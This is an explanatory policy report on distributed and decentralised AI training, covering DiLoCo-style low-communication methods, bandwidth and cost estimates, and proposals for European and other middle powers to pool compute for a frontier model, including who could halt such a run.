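# Decentralised AI training and public policy: pooled compute among middle powers and the missing off switch

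## What distributed and decentralised training are

Distributed and decentralised training are ways of training one artificial intelligence (AI) model on computers in different places, sometimes thousands of kilometres apart. Until recently, developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly trained each model in a single data centre because the chips had to exchange very large amounts of data every few seconds. Since about 2023, researchers have made these exchanges much less frequent, so links between cities or continents, and in some cases ordinary internet connections, can carry them.

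Governments have taken an interest because most countries' AI chips are spread across many modest sites. Middle powers, meaning states with substantial economic or technical strength but far less AI capacity than the United States or China, might together train a large model that none of them could train alone. But specialists in AI regulation worry that a training run spread over enough independent computers might have no off switch, meaning that no identifiable person or body could stop it and keep it stopped.

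### How a model is trained

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, with fixed rules for combining them. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them in repeated steps. In each step, software feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the actual next tokens, and works out what small change to each weight would have reduced the error. The gradient is the list of these changes. A procedure known as an optimiser then uses the gradient to update the weights. A large run takes hundreds of thousands of steps and trillions of tokens. The computing power it uses, or compute, is usually counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

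The developer periodically saves the state of the run as a checkpoint. If a fault occurs, training can resume from the checkpoint on the same machines or on others. When training ends, the developer may keep the weights private and sell access to the model, or release the model with open weights so that anyone can download and run it.

No single chip could finish such a job in a useful time, so developers divide the text among many. In the usual arrangement, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the data. After every batch, the groups average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy. Without this exchange, the copies drift apart because each learns from different text, and an update computed on one copy fits the others less and less well. Standard training therefore sends a message about as large as the model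 at every step, and the chips wait until it arrives.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) illustrates how communication delays leave chips idle. If chips take four seconds to process a batch and one second to exchange results, they are idle for a fifth of the time, which is tolerable. If the exchange crosses the public internet and takes a minute, they compute for only 6.25% of the time. Developers therefore prefer to train at one site, where, as *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes, several thousand devices draw power in the same place and are connected by high-bandwidth cables. But electricity demand is now a reason to spread training across sites. By mid-2025 the largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts, and projections cited by Kryś and colleagues reach five gigawatts or more by 2030, which is difficult to obtain at any one location.

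### Many local steps, one combined update

Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), the technique that did most to make training less dependent on a single site. It lets copies of the model train separately and diverge for a while, then reconciles them.

At the start of a round every participating cluster, or worker, receives the same shared weights, written θ. Each worker trains its own copy on its own portion of the data for H steps, using an ordinary optimiser, and exchanges nothing with the others in the meantime. H might be 500. Worker *i* then holds altered weights θ*ᵢ*, and the difference between θ and θ*ᵢ* sums up everything it has learned in the round. With *k* workers, the average of these differences is

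Δ = (1/*k*) × Σ (θ − θ*ᵢ*).

A second, "outer" optimiser treats Δ as a single gradient for the shared model. It uses momentum, which carries forward part of the direction of earlier rounds. The updated θ goes back to all the workers, and the next round begins. A central server can do the averaging, but the workers can also compute the average among themselves, and a run built that way has no central machine to shut down.

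The method performed poorly when Douillard and colleagues simply averaged the weights instead of using an outer optimiser with momentum. With momentum, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters to a perplexity of 15.02. The training consisted of 24,000 ordinary steps followed by 128 rounds of 500 steps. (Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.) A conventional run with the same compute and data, exchanging gradients at every step, reached 15.30. Increasing the number of local steps between exchanges from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

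In the illustration by Kryś and colleagues, 500 local steps take about 33 minutes and the exchange that follows takes one minute, so the chips are computing over 97% of the time.

### Five thousand years, and how to shorten them

Whether this suffices depends on the size of the model and the quality of the connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an essay from a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, considers training a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese system with 671 billion parameters, if participants had to synchronise it at every step over connections with a typical household upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps). DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which makes about 235,000 updates at 63 million tokens a batch. For each update, a participant must send 671 billion 32-bit numbers and receive as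 many back. That is about 43 trillion bits, which take about eight days to transfer at 60 Mbps, so all the updates would take roughly 5,000 years.

The calculation covers only transmission time, not computing time. DiLoCo takes up to 500 local steps between exchanges, which cuts traffic up to 500-fold and would reduce 5,000 years to ten. That is still too slow for training a model of this size over household connections, so the messages have to shrink as well. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32, as some later versions of the method do, would reduce the ten years to about fifteen months. A faster connection saves more time. At 5 gigabits per second (Gbps), transmission would take about 60 years with step-by-step exchange and about six weeks with DiLoCo, even at 32 bits.

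That last figure is plausible for professional data centres. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, which he regards as relatively achievable with data centres' existing connections. The original DiLoCo made exchanges less frequent but no smaller, so the link had to carry the whole model at once. Google's engineers now divide the weights into fragments and send them in turn while the chips continue computing. In a simulation with eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 Gbps to 0.84 Gbps.

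It is less clear how much this saving reduces model quality. Douillard and colleagues claimed parity or better in 2023, whereas Epoch AI reports a small reduction in performance that grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI reads *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) as showing that going from one node (one participating computer or cluster) to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. By naive extrapolation, a run on 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute as a centralised one for the same result. Google's more recent tests look better. Douillard gives an average benchmark score of 64.1% for models trained by the new method and 64.4% for conventional ones.

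Decentralised training compared much less favourably with centralised training in a test across three public supercomputers. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters across them and reached a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for a centralised run with the same number of tokens and steps (lower is better). Part of the gap may come from the model's small size. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) find that their method compares better with conventional training as models grow, although their comparisons stop at nine billion parameters. On this evidence, a coalition with a dozen large clusters should lose less model quality than a network of thousands of volunteers, and it would also have faster connections.

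Every DiLoCo worker must hold the entire model, and a model with 671 billion weights takes up about 1.3 terabytes even at 16 bits per weight, not counting the optimiser's working data. A national cluster has enough memory for this, unlike a home computer. Projects that rely on smaller machines have therefore tried model parallelism, in which each participant holds only some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next participant.

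Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines even better. In this later stage of training, a model attempts problems and learns from the scored attempts. Kryś and colleagues note that the model may make a thousand passes generating attempts for each pass that changes its weights. Distant computers can generate the attempts and send back only text and scores, while a smaller group of well-connected chips updates the weights.

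### Who takes part, and who coordinates

Companies and volunteers can use the same algorithms under very different forms of control, and writers on policy often use "distributed" and "decentralised" as though they meant the same thing. Kryś and colleagues propose to separate them. Distributed training, in their terms, uses physically distant pools of compute with a central entity coordinating the process. Decentralised training draws on compute that a community contributes, without such an entity. They also sort training runs by the number of parties that supply compute and the number of places where it stands:

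| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised: Grok 3 (xAI) | Distributed: GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| Many parties | Multi-party centralised: no known example | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) |

INTELLECT-1 is a ten-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained on chips on several continents, synchronising about every 38 minutes. Its place in the table depends on the number of parties and locations, whereas the definitions depend on whether a run has a coordinator, meaning the person, body or software that admits participants, combines their updates and can end the run. This is a problem because a run can have many parties and locations and still have a coordinator. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol was fully decentralised when they wrote in mid-2025, and their slides mark the absence of a central coordinating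 entity as something "to be achieved".

A training network can remain centralised in two ways. Its algorithm may route all synchronisation through a single server, or an organisation may assign work to the chips, monitor them and manage resources. A full peer-to-peer network would have neither. New machines could join without anyone's approval, participants would verify each other's work with cryptographic proofs, and peers would synchronise directly.

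A training run can still have a central coordinator even if its clusters don't wait for one another. In Google's newest design, they work this way so that a fault in one need not stall the others, but a central "syncer" still collects their work, merges it and sends out the result. The syncer also keeps the step count that determines when training ends.

### The case of several governments

Kryś and colleagues say little about states that combine their own machines, beyond remarking that training without moving data across borders could support international cooperation. A run on chips contributed by several governments or their institutions would sit beside INTELLECT-1 in the table, with many parties and many locations. Their definitions would still normally class it as distributed, because the participants would appoint someone to run it. The definitions are a better guide than the table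 to who can halt a run.

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) examine the European version in *Pooling Europe's compute*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They argue that distributed training adds no chips, but determines whether Europe can use the chips it has as one resource or must leave them in clusters too small to train the most advanced models. They propose building on the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the body through which European states already acquire and share supercomputers, and they expect the approach to make it easier to bring in countries outside the European Union.

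Some of the technology a coalition would need already exists. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes how three American nuclear-weapons laboratories continued training models of up to 70 billion parameters. Each laboratory kept its data at home, and a central server combined the weights. All three laboratories, however, answer to one government. A coalition may struggle with coordination between people and institutions, which in the experience of Kotevska and colleagues is the most common reason such federations fail, with contracts and approvals determining how fast the work moves.

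The run by Palanciyan and colleagues joined three supercomputers up to 7,400 kilometres apart: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. A coordinator on a single virtual machine kept the only authoritative record of which blocks of text were unassigned, in use or finished. It assigned blocks to each site for a limited time and took them back if the site stopped responding. The server that combined the weights rejected any update based on an outdated version of the model. Each site saved a checkpoint before it reported a block as finished, so that its saved weights always matched its record of the data used.

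Each supercomputer's own scheduling system determined when its share of the work could start. Control was therefore split between whoever ran the coordinating machine, who could end the joint run, and the hosts, who could each withdraw their own chips. The paper describes the system's value as "operational rather than competitive". That is fair, since the model was small and performed worse than its centralised rival, but the system's operation is what matters for this report.

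### What compute governance takes for granted

Compute governance is the regulation of AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Kryś, Sharma and Egan's slides, following Girish Sastry and colleagues (2024), list four properties that make this approach appealing: compute is detectable, quantifiable, excludable and concentrated. A site that draws 100 megawatts is hard to hide, an inspector can count the chips in it, a supplier can refuse to sell chips, and only a few companies own enough of them to matter. Laws that impose duties on training runs above a certain amount of compute rely on the same properties.

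All this assumes that frontier training needs a few large, visible sites. Epoch AI argues that governments can regulate frontier models fairly easily as long as only a handful of very large firms can train them economically, in a few massive data centres or in smaller ones connected by dedicated fibre. If training across thousands of computers on the open internet became practical at frontier scale, it says, regulators would be left "scrambling to catch up".

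How far the assumption fails depends on the kind of run. When a company spreads a run over five sites, each may be smaller and less conspicuous, but one owner is still responsible for all of it. A pooled run has several owners, but all are governments or public bodies with known addresses, so getting them to agree is likely to be harder than finding them. An open volunteer network makes detection, counting and exclusion all harder, because each contribution can be small and its owner may be in any country. Even such a network needs chips. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need, and they expect export controls on chips to stay relevant for the foreseeable future.

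### Which states are middle powers

In writing on AI, the term "middle power" describes a country's position relative to the United States and China more than its rank in any table. The Brookings Institution's *Middle power AI agency* (2026) applies it to "Europe, Japan, South Korea, and others", defining the group as those that cannot match either country across everything AI requires, from chips and energy to models and applications. The paper treats Europe as one state, although it complains that European countries still compete over where to put compute and whose national champion will lead. It proposes that middle powers pool what requires scale, including major training runs, while each country keeps control over how it applies the results.

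## The case for middle powers pooling their compute

Advocates of pooling think that a middle power acting alone has two poor options. It can rely on American or Chinese frontier models, the most capable available, and accept that the supplier or its government may restrict them. Or it can limit its use of these models and risk falling behind economically and militarily. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls these outcomes dependency and weakness, and proposes that mid-sized economies avoid both by building frontier models together. The danger of dependency became more concrete in June 2026. Maximilian Negele, who worked on both the *Blueprint* and the RAND study of Europe, had just published an essay predicting that Europe would lose access to frontier models by 2029. Something of the kind happened within days, and Tech Policy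 Press interviewed him afterwards.

### Power, compute and politics

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele think Europe is weak in frontier AI mainly because it lacks capital, which distributed training does nothing to fix. Their argument is about the narrower problem of establishing a single site for a frontier run in Europe, which is hard because large power connections take years, the chips are few and scattered, and governments struggle to agree.

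The largest AI clusters had a capacity of about 13 megawatts in 2019. By 2025, xAI's Colossus in the United States had reached an estimated 280 to 300 megawatts, roughly the demand of 250,000 European households, according to a report quoted by Euronews (2026). A grid operator may have to make costly upgrades before it can connect a site this large. Waits for a European grid connection can be up to seven to ten years, according to *Easing data centre integration in Europe*, a presentation for the think tank Agora Energiewende (Kuneman, 2026).

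A coalition that wants a gigawatt at one site must wait until the lines and substations there can carry the load. If it instead requests 100 megawatts at each of ten sites, it can choose places where the grid has room and wait in several national queues at once. It will have the full gigawatt when the last site is connected, but it can start training before then. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele add that utilities are typically more willing to commit power to several smaller sites than to one multi-gigawatt facility. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* makes a similar case for companies, which could build near existing power plants with a few hundred megawatts each to spare.

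A distributed run can also use electricity more flexibly, because one site can reduce its demand while the others carry on. This suits the "non-firm" connections recommended by the International Energy Agency (IEA), under which a user accepts occasional cuts in supply and can connect sooner where the grid is short of capacity. None of this reduces the total electricity the chips need, and some places are closed to smaller sites too. Kuneman mentions, for example, limits on data centre expansion already in force in Dublin.

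The claim about compute is more modest, because pooling would let Europe use its chips together but still leave it with less than a tenth as many as the United States. A training run that needs 50,000 chips for three months would take a cluster of 5,000 chips two and a half years, by which time the model would be obsolete. Ten such clusters working together could finish in somewhat over three months, allowing for the efficiency lost by exchanging data infrequently. Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, argues that Europe's share of world compute would allow work close to the frontier if it were concentrated in just a few facilities. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele argue that it may no longer need to be so concentrated.

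The political argument for using several sites is that a single site gives its host country the investment and the influence, while the others must help pay for it. With several sites, more governments get something in return for their money. A country outside the EU could take part by connecting a cluster on its own territory, which is a smaller step than financing a data centre abroad. EuroHPC, the joint supercomputing body, could provide the institutional framework.

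However, political fairness and cheap, clean electricity may favour different sites. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, supports linking Europe's AI supercomputers so that researchers anywhere can use them, but it wants the EU to concentrate its planned "gigafactories" in the countries with the cleanest power. The EU plans five of these centres, each with the equivalent of at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. Distributed training eases the conflict because smaller sites can go in more places, but a coalition that gives every member a site will still have to put some where power is dirty or expensive.

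Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend preparing for a joint training run but do not call for one. They want the European association of grid operators and the European Commission's energy department to assess spare grid capacity, and the Commission's digital department to assess spare capacity in cross-border fibre. The EU would publish a reference document on AI infrastructure, make it easier to connect sites to the main fibre lines and have its AI Office follow the technology. They also propose faster and more uniform permits and grid connections, a portfolio of pre-approved sites, and using the planned Cloud and AI Development Act to clarify how rules on data protection and sovereignty apply when training-related data crosses borders within the EU. Most of these measures would also help ordinary data centres, so governments would lose little by adopting them even if distributed training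 worked less well than hoped.

### A partnership of "bridge powers"

Abecassis and colleagues propose a joint project among "bridge powers", roughly what others call middle powers. The paper's 29 contributors include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and researchers from Europe, India and South Korea. They don't list the project's members, leaving the founding states to decide who joins. Each member could contribute money, compute, data or people, and its right to use the resulting models could depend on how much it contributed.

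The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, because Abecassis and colleagues think leading researchers need to work together in sufficient numbers. The facilities would use compute at other sites through distributed training, but Abecassis and colleagues concede that concentrated compute will keep a marginal performance advantage. Member states would oversee the project, and an appointed leadership would run it with enough autonomy to avoid the slow consensus-building that has hampered some multinational projects.

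That leadership would be the run's coordinator, so governments would know whom to tell to stop. The *Blueprint* lets the founders decide how to share the finished model, and whether governments could withdraw it depends on that decision. The founders might license the model, operate it centrally and give members access, or release it openly. Nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded its weights.

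The claim that all this is feasible rests mainly on compute and talent. Abecassis and colleagues cite Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, which has 24,000 AI chips; France's Alice Recoque, due in 2026; and the five gigafactories, which they expected by 2027. They think using such machines together would probably be enough for frontier models in the next few years, although keeping up would take significantly more investment. The estimate assumes that American companies keep selling the chips. The estimate also depends on the gigafactories, which still need most of their funding. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung, the EU's €20 billion fund covers only about a third of the capital cost of each.

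Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent middle powers can now draw on, because it includes people who left for California long ago. Abecassis and colleagues hope to bring many of them home with high salaries and a project they would be proud to work on. Data is a smaller part of the case. Most training text is public, but members could share the cost of cleaning it and of paying experts to label examples, which companies now do privately at great expense.

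Two of their claims about scale are harder to reconcile. They want members to pool compute because none has enough, yet they also argue that the partnership need not match American spending, since DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came close to the frontier with less. Both can be true if better methods help only above some minimum amount of compute. But the more a project can achieve through better methods, the less it gains from combining ten clusters instead of using the best one.

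Open-weight models raise a similar difficulty, because a government that can download a model nearly as good as the best has less reason to build its own. The *Blueprint* says in one place that open-weight models trail the best by three months, and in another by more than six. Abecassis and colleagues answer that the gap will probably grow, because security agencies will press developers not to release models with dangerous capabilities.

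### What CERN and Airbus pooled

The *Blueprint* cites the European particle physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that neither is a direct parallel and that a partnership would have to move much faster than such projects usually do.

CERN's members pool money, paying in agreed proportions into one organisation that builds accelerators near Geneva few of them could afford alone. This is a good model for the core facilities in the *Blueprint* and for sharing the cost of a new data centre, but a poor one for a training run across existing national clusters, in which each government keeps its own machine on its own soil and can withdraw it. CERN also publishes its results, so its members have little to quarrel about once the work is done. A frontier model has commercial and military uses, and the states that paid for it may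 not want to share it. Members of a compute pool would also have to agree on new spending repeatedly, because newer chips overtake a training cluster within a few years, whereas an accelerator can serve physicists for decades.

Airbus began as a consortium of national aerospace companies with government support, and its partners divided up the aircraft. British factories make wings, German ones make sections of fuselage, and workers in Toulouse and elsewhere assemble them. Training with DiLoCo has no such division, since every site does the same work on different text. This helps a coalition in one respect, because training could continue, though more slowly, without the British chips, whereas an aircraft cannot fly without its British wings. The Airbus comparison fits the work around training better, since one country could prepare the data while another tests the model. Airbus also had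 to sell its aircraft, so sales showed the partners whether the project was succeeding. A model that governments commission for their own use may face no such test.

### Swapping access and sharing the fixed cost

Shortly before India's AI summit in February 2026, the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, published *Capability club* on its website. The paper proposes that the EU start a club with like-minded economies such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would fund joint research into alternatives to today's methods, including AI for robots, in the hope of making frontier development cheaper. They would also offer their systems to countries in the global south that must otherwise choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

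Under the proposal, the EU would let other members use its gigafactories in return for a reasonable payment and access to their machines, such as Britain's AI Research Resource. This requires no distributed training. A Canadian laboratory could book time at a gigafactory and train its model there in the usual way, and the host could end the run by switching off one building. This would be simpler than a pooled run, but smaller, because each project could use only the chips its host can spare.

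The club would leave common rules for later. Japan's AI law puts innovation first and India favours light regulation, so ECFR expects members to agree on development more easily than on governance. That may well be right, but without common rules, members who train a model together would have no agreed procedure for ordering a halt.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI website by contributors to the *Blueprint*, makes an economic argument for sharing only the training. It compares training a model to writing a book, which costs the same however many people read it. Inference, or running the finished model for users, is like printing copies, and its cost grows with the number of readers. Countries can therefore train a model together and each run it themselves, which leaves every government in control of its sensitive applications. The comparison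 makes training look too much like a single expense. According to the *Blueprint* itself, staying at the frontier takes repeated training runs, many experiments and a good deal of failed work, so the partners would have to keep paying for training.

The post also allows for American participation. It cites the Trillion Parameter Consortium, in which supercomputing centres and laboratories from several countries, including the United States, work together on very large models for science. It also cites a collaboration between GENCI, the French supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol on training methods that keep each country's data within its borders. These examples are better evidence of willingness to cooperate than of ability to train a frontier model, since the consortium's purpose is scientific and the Franco-British project is still research into the method.

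### Training one model on several public supercomputers

BOOM is the most fully described attempt at a large pooled training run in Europe. The project aims to train a multilingual model with 14 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens, using machines at three or more institutions. In *BOOM*, Ciccone lists seven European systems that together hold about 71,000 AI chips, ranging from 24,000 in JUPITER to 1,500 in France's Jean Zay. He wants to show that public machines can train large models if researchers combine them.

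The researchers planned to train on one supercomputer first and then continue across several. EuroHPC granted them 250,000 chip-hours over three months on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. There they trained the model on 2.5 trillion tokens, running 400 H100 chips for 21 days at 33% of their theoretical peak speed. This used about 200,000 chip-hours. At the same speed, training on all 11 trillion tokens would take about 880,000 chip-hours, three and a half times the grant, so a team with one allocation has reason to look for others.

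In the second stage, the team planned to restart from a checkpoint saved after one trillion tokens and test DiLoCo with 100 local steps between exchanges and smaller messages of 4 to 8 bits per number. They would compare the results with the single-site run. A proof of concept would follow, and then clusters in more countries. *LLMs pretraining* (Mom, 2025), a set of slides by an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, describes the same order of first releasing a small model to show that training across national clusters works, then gathering enough compute for a big one. BOOM has completed only conventional training on one machine. Ciccone describes the multi-site run as a next step, and the team does not appear to have published a result from it by October 2026.

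The obstacles Ciccone describes make the delay unsurprising. Users of public supercomputers queue for time, and a job may run for only one to three days before it has to stop. The machines are often down for maintenance. For security reasons, their computing nodes usually have no internet connection, and MareNostrum 5 had none for this project. Ciccone's only remedy is to negotiate with the administrators and their superiors. AI World's *EU AI development as a federated design problem* (2026) treats hardware as "the easy part" of a joint European model and governance as the hard one, based on the original DiLoCo experiments, which took place inside one company. When several public institutions are involved, getting their machines to run and communicate at the same time is partly a governance problem.

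Palanciyan and colleagues did get a cross-border run to work, with a model less than a twentieth the size of BOOM's. Besides the three-site run described earlier, they trained on just two of the machines, the Dutch Snellius and the Finnish LUMI. This took 19 hours and 48 minutes, while conventional training on Snellius alone took 5 hours and 41 minutes. The two-machine run also produced a worse model, with a perplexity of 37.5 compared with 28.2.

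Some of the causes can be remedied. When both sites received equal work, the faster one was idle for 75% of each round, and giving it a larger share reduced this to 8%. Exchanging weights and saving checkpoints took about 110 seconds a round, which was 32% of the total time with 100 local steps per round but 5.7% with 1,000. The three-site run produced a better model than the two-site run, but Frontier and LUMI, which had trained together, dropped out partway through, and Snellius continued alone.

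Queues may be the greater problem. Palanciyan and colleagues projected how long a training run of 100 billion tokens would take on Snellius and LUMI. With almost no queue at either site, the two machines together would finish in 1.11 days. With a 40-hour queue at LUMI, Snellius would finish alone in 1.58 days, before LUMI had started. Researchers with ordinary allocations cannot avoid this by reserving the machines, but governments could do so for a joint project if they were willing to make their own scientists wait.

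American laboratories have worked with larger models, but on easier tasks. The three nuclear-weapons laboratories that Kotevska and colleagues describe took versions of Llama, which Meta had already trained, and trained them further on recent scientific papers. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and elsewhere connected four US Department of Energy supercomputers and adapted an already trained language model to chemistry. In *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (2026), they too report that scheduling is a critical open problem.

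### What Europe has funded

EuroHPC has granted computing time to other projects with the same aim as BOOM. Under EuroHPC JU's *Cross-Facility Federated Learning*, researchers received 32,000 node-hours (a node here is a single server with several chips) on MareNostrum 5, from November 2024 to November 2025, to pre-train versions of LLaMA and Mixtral across several leading supercomputers. Two larger awards followed for a planned "EURO STACK" model. EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of Large Language Models* records 600,000 node-hours on Leonardo in Italy, from August 2025, for a version with 27 billion parameters. EuroHPC JU's *Joint Proof of Concept* records another 800,000 on LUMI, from November 2025, for a version with 32 billion parameters, which is enough to keep about 360 servers busy for three months.

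The 32-billion-parameter run would also have a central coordinator, software called SYNNQ Pulse. It would assign portions of the data to each site, check the weights that came back, discard suspicious ones and merge the rest. The project summary ends with the claim that the training "proves" the method to be scalable, secure and efficient, but the rest is a plan with no results. Each of the three awards covers time on only one supercomputer, so the researchers would have to obtain time on the others separately.

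The most ambitious recent commitment is to EUROPA, a consortium that won a European competition to build an open-source model with 400 billion parameters. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* reports that the winner may use up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total capacity for a year, on one or more supercomputers. The consortium could therefore train the model in one country or across several. The award is far smaller than what advocates of pooling have in mind, which is for governments to devote a large part of their machines to a single run.

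Other European developers work in several places but do not train one model across them. OpenEuroLLM (2026), a project to build open models for the EU's languages, has put shared datasets on LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum so that teams do not have to store their own copies. CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe* describes a 22-billion-parameter model, larger than BOOM's, that its developers trained from scratch on MareNostrum 5 alone.

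For models of this size, pooling gets around small allocations of computing time, but a larger allocation on one machine would work as well. EGI, a federation of European computing centres, began work in 2022 on connecting national supercomputers to its network, which now includes AI chips at seven sites. Yet *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure* (2026) says one remaining challenge is a shortage of well-defined uses that require supercomputers and cloud services to work together. Training a model too large for any one public machine would be such a use, and EUROPA's model may be the first.

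## The case that pooling is not enough

Some critics of a joint frontier model think middle powers could not build one because their coalition would fall apart. Others think they could, but that it would cost too much or that the same money and diplomatic effort would achieve more elsewhere. Most of these arguments appear in Anton Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026), though it also explains in detail how middle powers might build one. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expects some readers to take the essay as a plan and others as proof that the plan would never work. He wrote it in June 2026, just after the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from using the leading models of Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

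### The price of reaching the frontier

Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. He does not calculate this from the size of a training run. He assumes that the project would need roughly as much compute as one major American developer has already scheduled, with less of it for serving customers and perhaps more for research. That comes to about 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is newer and faster than the H100, and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. The other costs are smaller:

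| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented chips and public supercomputers until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, grid improvements and power plants | $13 billion |
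| Access to foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

These add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht warns that he is no expert on chips and data centres and that his numbers "might be off by a lot", though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. Some of the figures are loose. For example, he allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers on $5 million to $8 million a year, but their pay would come to less than $5 billion over four years. An error of that size hardly affects the total, but an error in the number of chips would affect it more, because chips and data centres account for more than half of it.

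Leicht argues that the few million dollars often quoted for training a Chinese model are misleading because they cover only the final run. A developer also needs compute for research experiments, for the AI agents that now write much of its code, and for the later stages of training, which have become much more expensive since 2025.

Europe's public machines are very small by comparison. The seven listed by BOOM have about 71,000 AI chips in total. Brookings reports that in July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven gigafactories, two more than it first planned. The plan includes up to €10 billion of public money, and the hope is that private investors will add at least €20 billion. If each gigafactory held 100,000 H100-equivalents, all seven together would have less than a quarter of the chips Leicht wants, and their chips would be slower. Leicht would spread his data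 centres over several countries, so distributed training could help the project use them together, but it would barely reduce the cost.

Whether the cost is too high depends partly on the comparison. It is $125 billion a year, while five American companies may invest more than $700 billion in 2026. It is about 5% of the roughly €2 trillion that public authorities in the EU spend each year on goods, services and works. Leicht likens the sum to the special debt packages Germany has taken on before. He doubts that cautious governments would risk it on a technology they still consider speculative, and he expects that in practice "none of this will happen".

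The falling cost of AI, which advocates of pooling can cite in reply, helps a coalition that is content to follow much more than one that wants to lead. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker 2025), a policy brief for Bertelsmann Stiftung and the think tank interface, cites estimates that the compute used to train leading models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and spending on training 2.4-fold. At those rates, the price of a training run of fixed size falls by about 45% a year, while the price of a run at the frontier more than doubles. Even if better methods halved the number of chips Leicht's project needed, its other costs would keep the total at around $350 billion.

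### Buying off members one at a time

Leicht considers money a more manageable problem than American opposition. He thinks the United States would try to break up the coalition by making separate offers to its members. It could promise a close ally large data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. He names Britain as the most likely recipient and asks whether anyone could count on it to refuse.

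The offer would be hard to resist because it could take effect at once, while Leicht expects the joint project to take about two years to deploy a frontier model, even if things go well. Each departure would make the project less likely to succeed, and so make the next offer more attractive to the remaining members. Washington could make the project fail without winning over every member.

Some countries might never join. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea could be relied on, given their security ties to the United States, and would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Members might also face pressure from Washington. As a sign of this, Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, about Pax Silica, the American-led agreement on AI supply chains. According to the draft, countries cannot commit to Pax Silica and also belong to "duplicative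 initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent, but the wording could also cover a middle-power project.

Leicht's remedy is for members to irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure access in advance. They would also own shares in the project and lose their initial investment if they left early. This would work well for money, which a government can pay into a joint company, and fairly well for staff, whom the company can employ directly. It would work less well for a national computing cluster, which the host government can still withdraw. The remedy therefore suits a jointly owned company better than a pooled training run on machines that each state keeps.

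It also makes joining riskier, which may put off the governments that most need persuading. A member that left because it thought the training had become dangerous would also lose its stake. Brookings relies more on making membership worthwhile. Countries would keep access to subsidised compute, shared models and each other's public contracts only as long as they contributed. They could still work with American or Chinese firms, provided they did not divert shared assets or undermine the coalition's security. These terms are easier to accept than Leicht's, but a large enough American offer could still draw members away.

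### What second place is worth

A cheaper project could aim to stay a few months behind the leaders, as Mistral and the Chinese developers try to do. Leicht thinks this would fail in the situation that justifies the project, where the United States keeps its best systems to itself and they bring decisive economic and military advantages. A slightly weaker model would then offer little protection. If the United States keeps selling its best systems, importing them costs far less than building a substitute.

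It would also be harder to follow the leading developers if they kept their best models hidden. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that others have already tested and obtain specialised training data more cheaply. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages.

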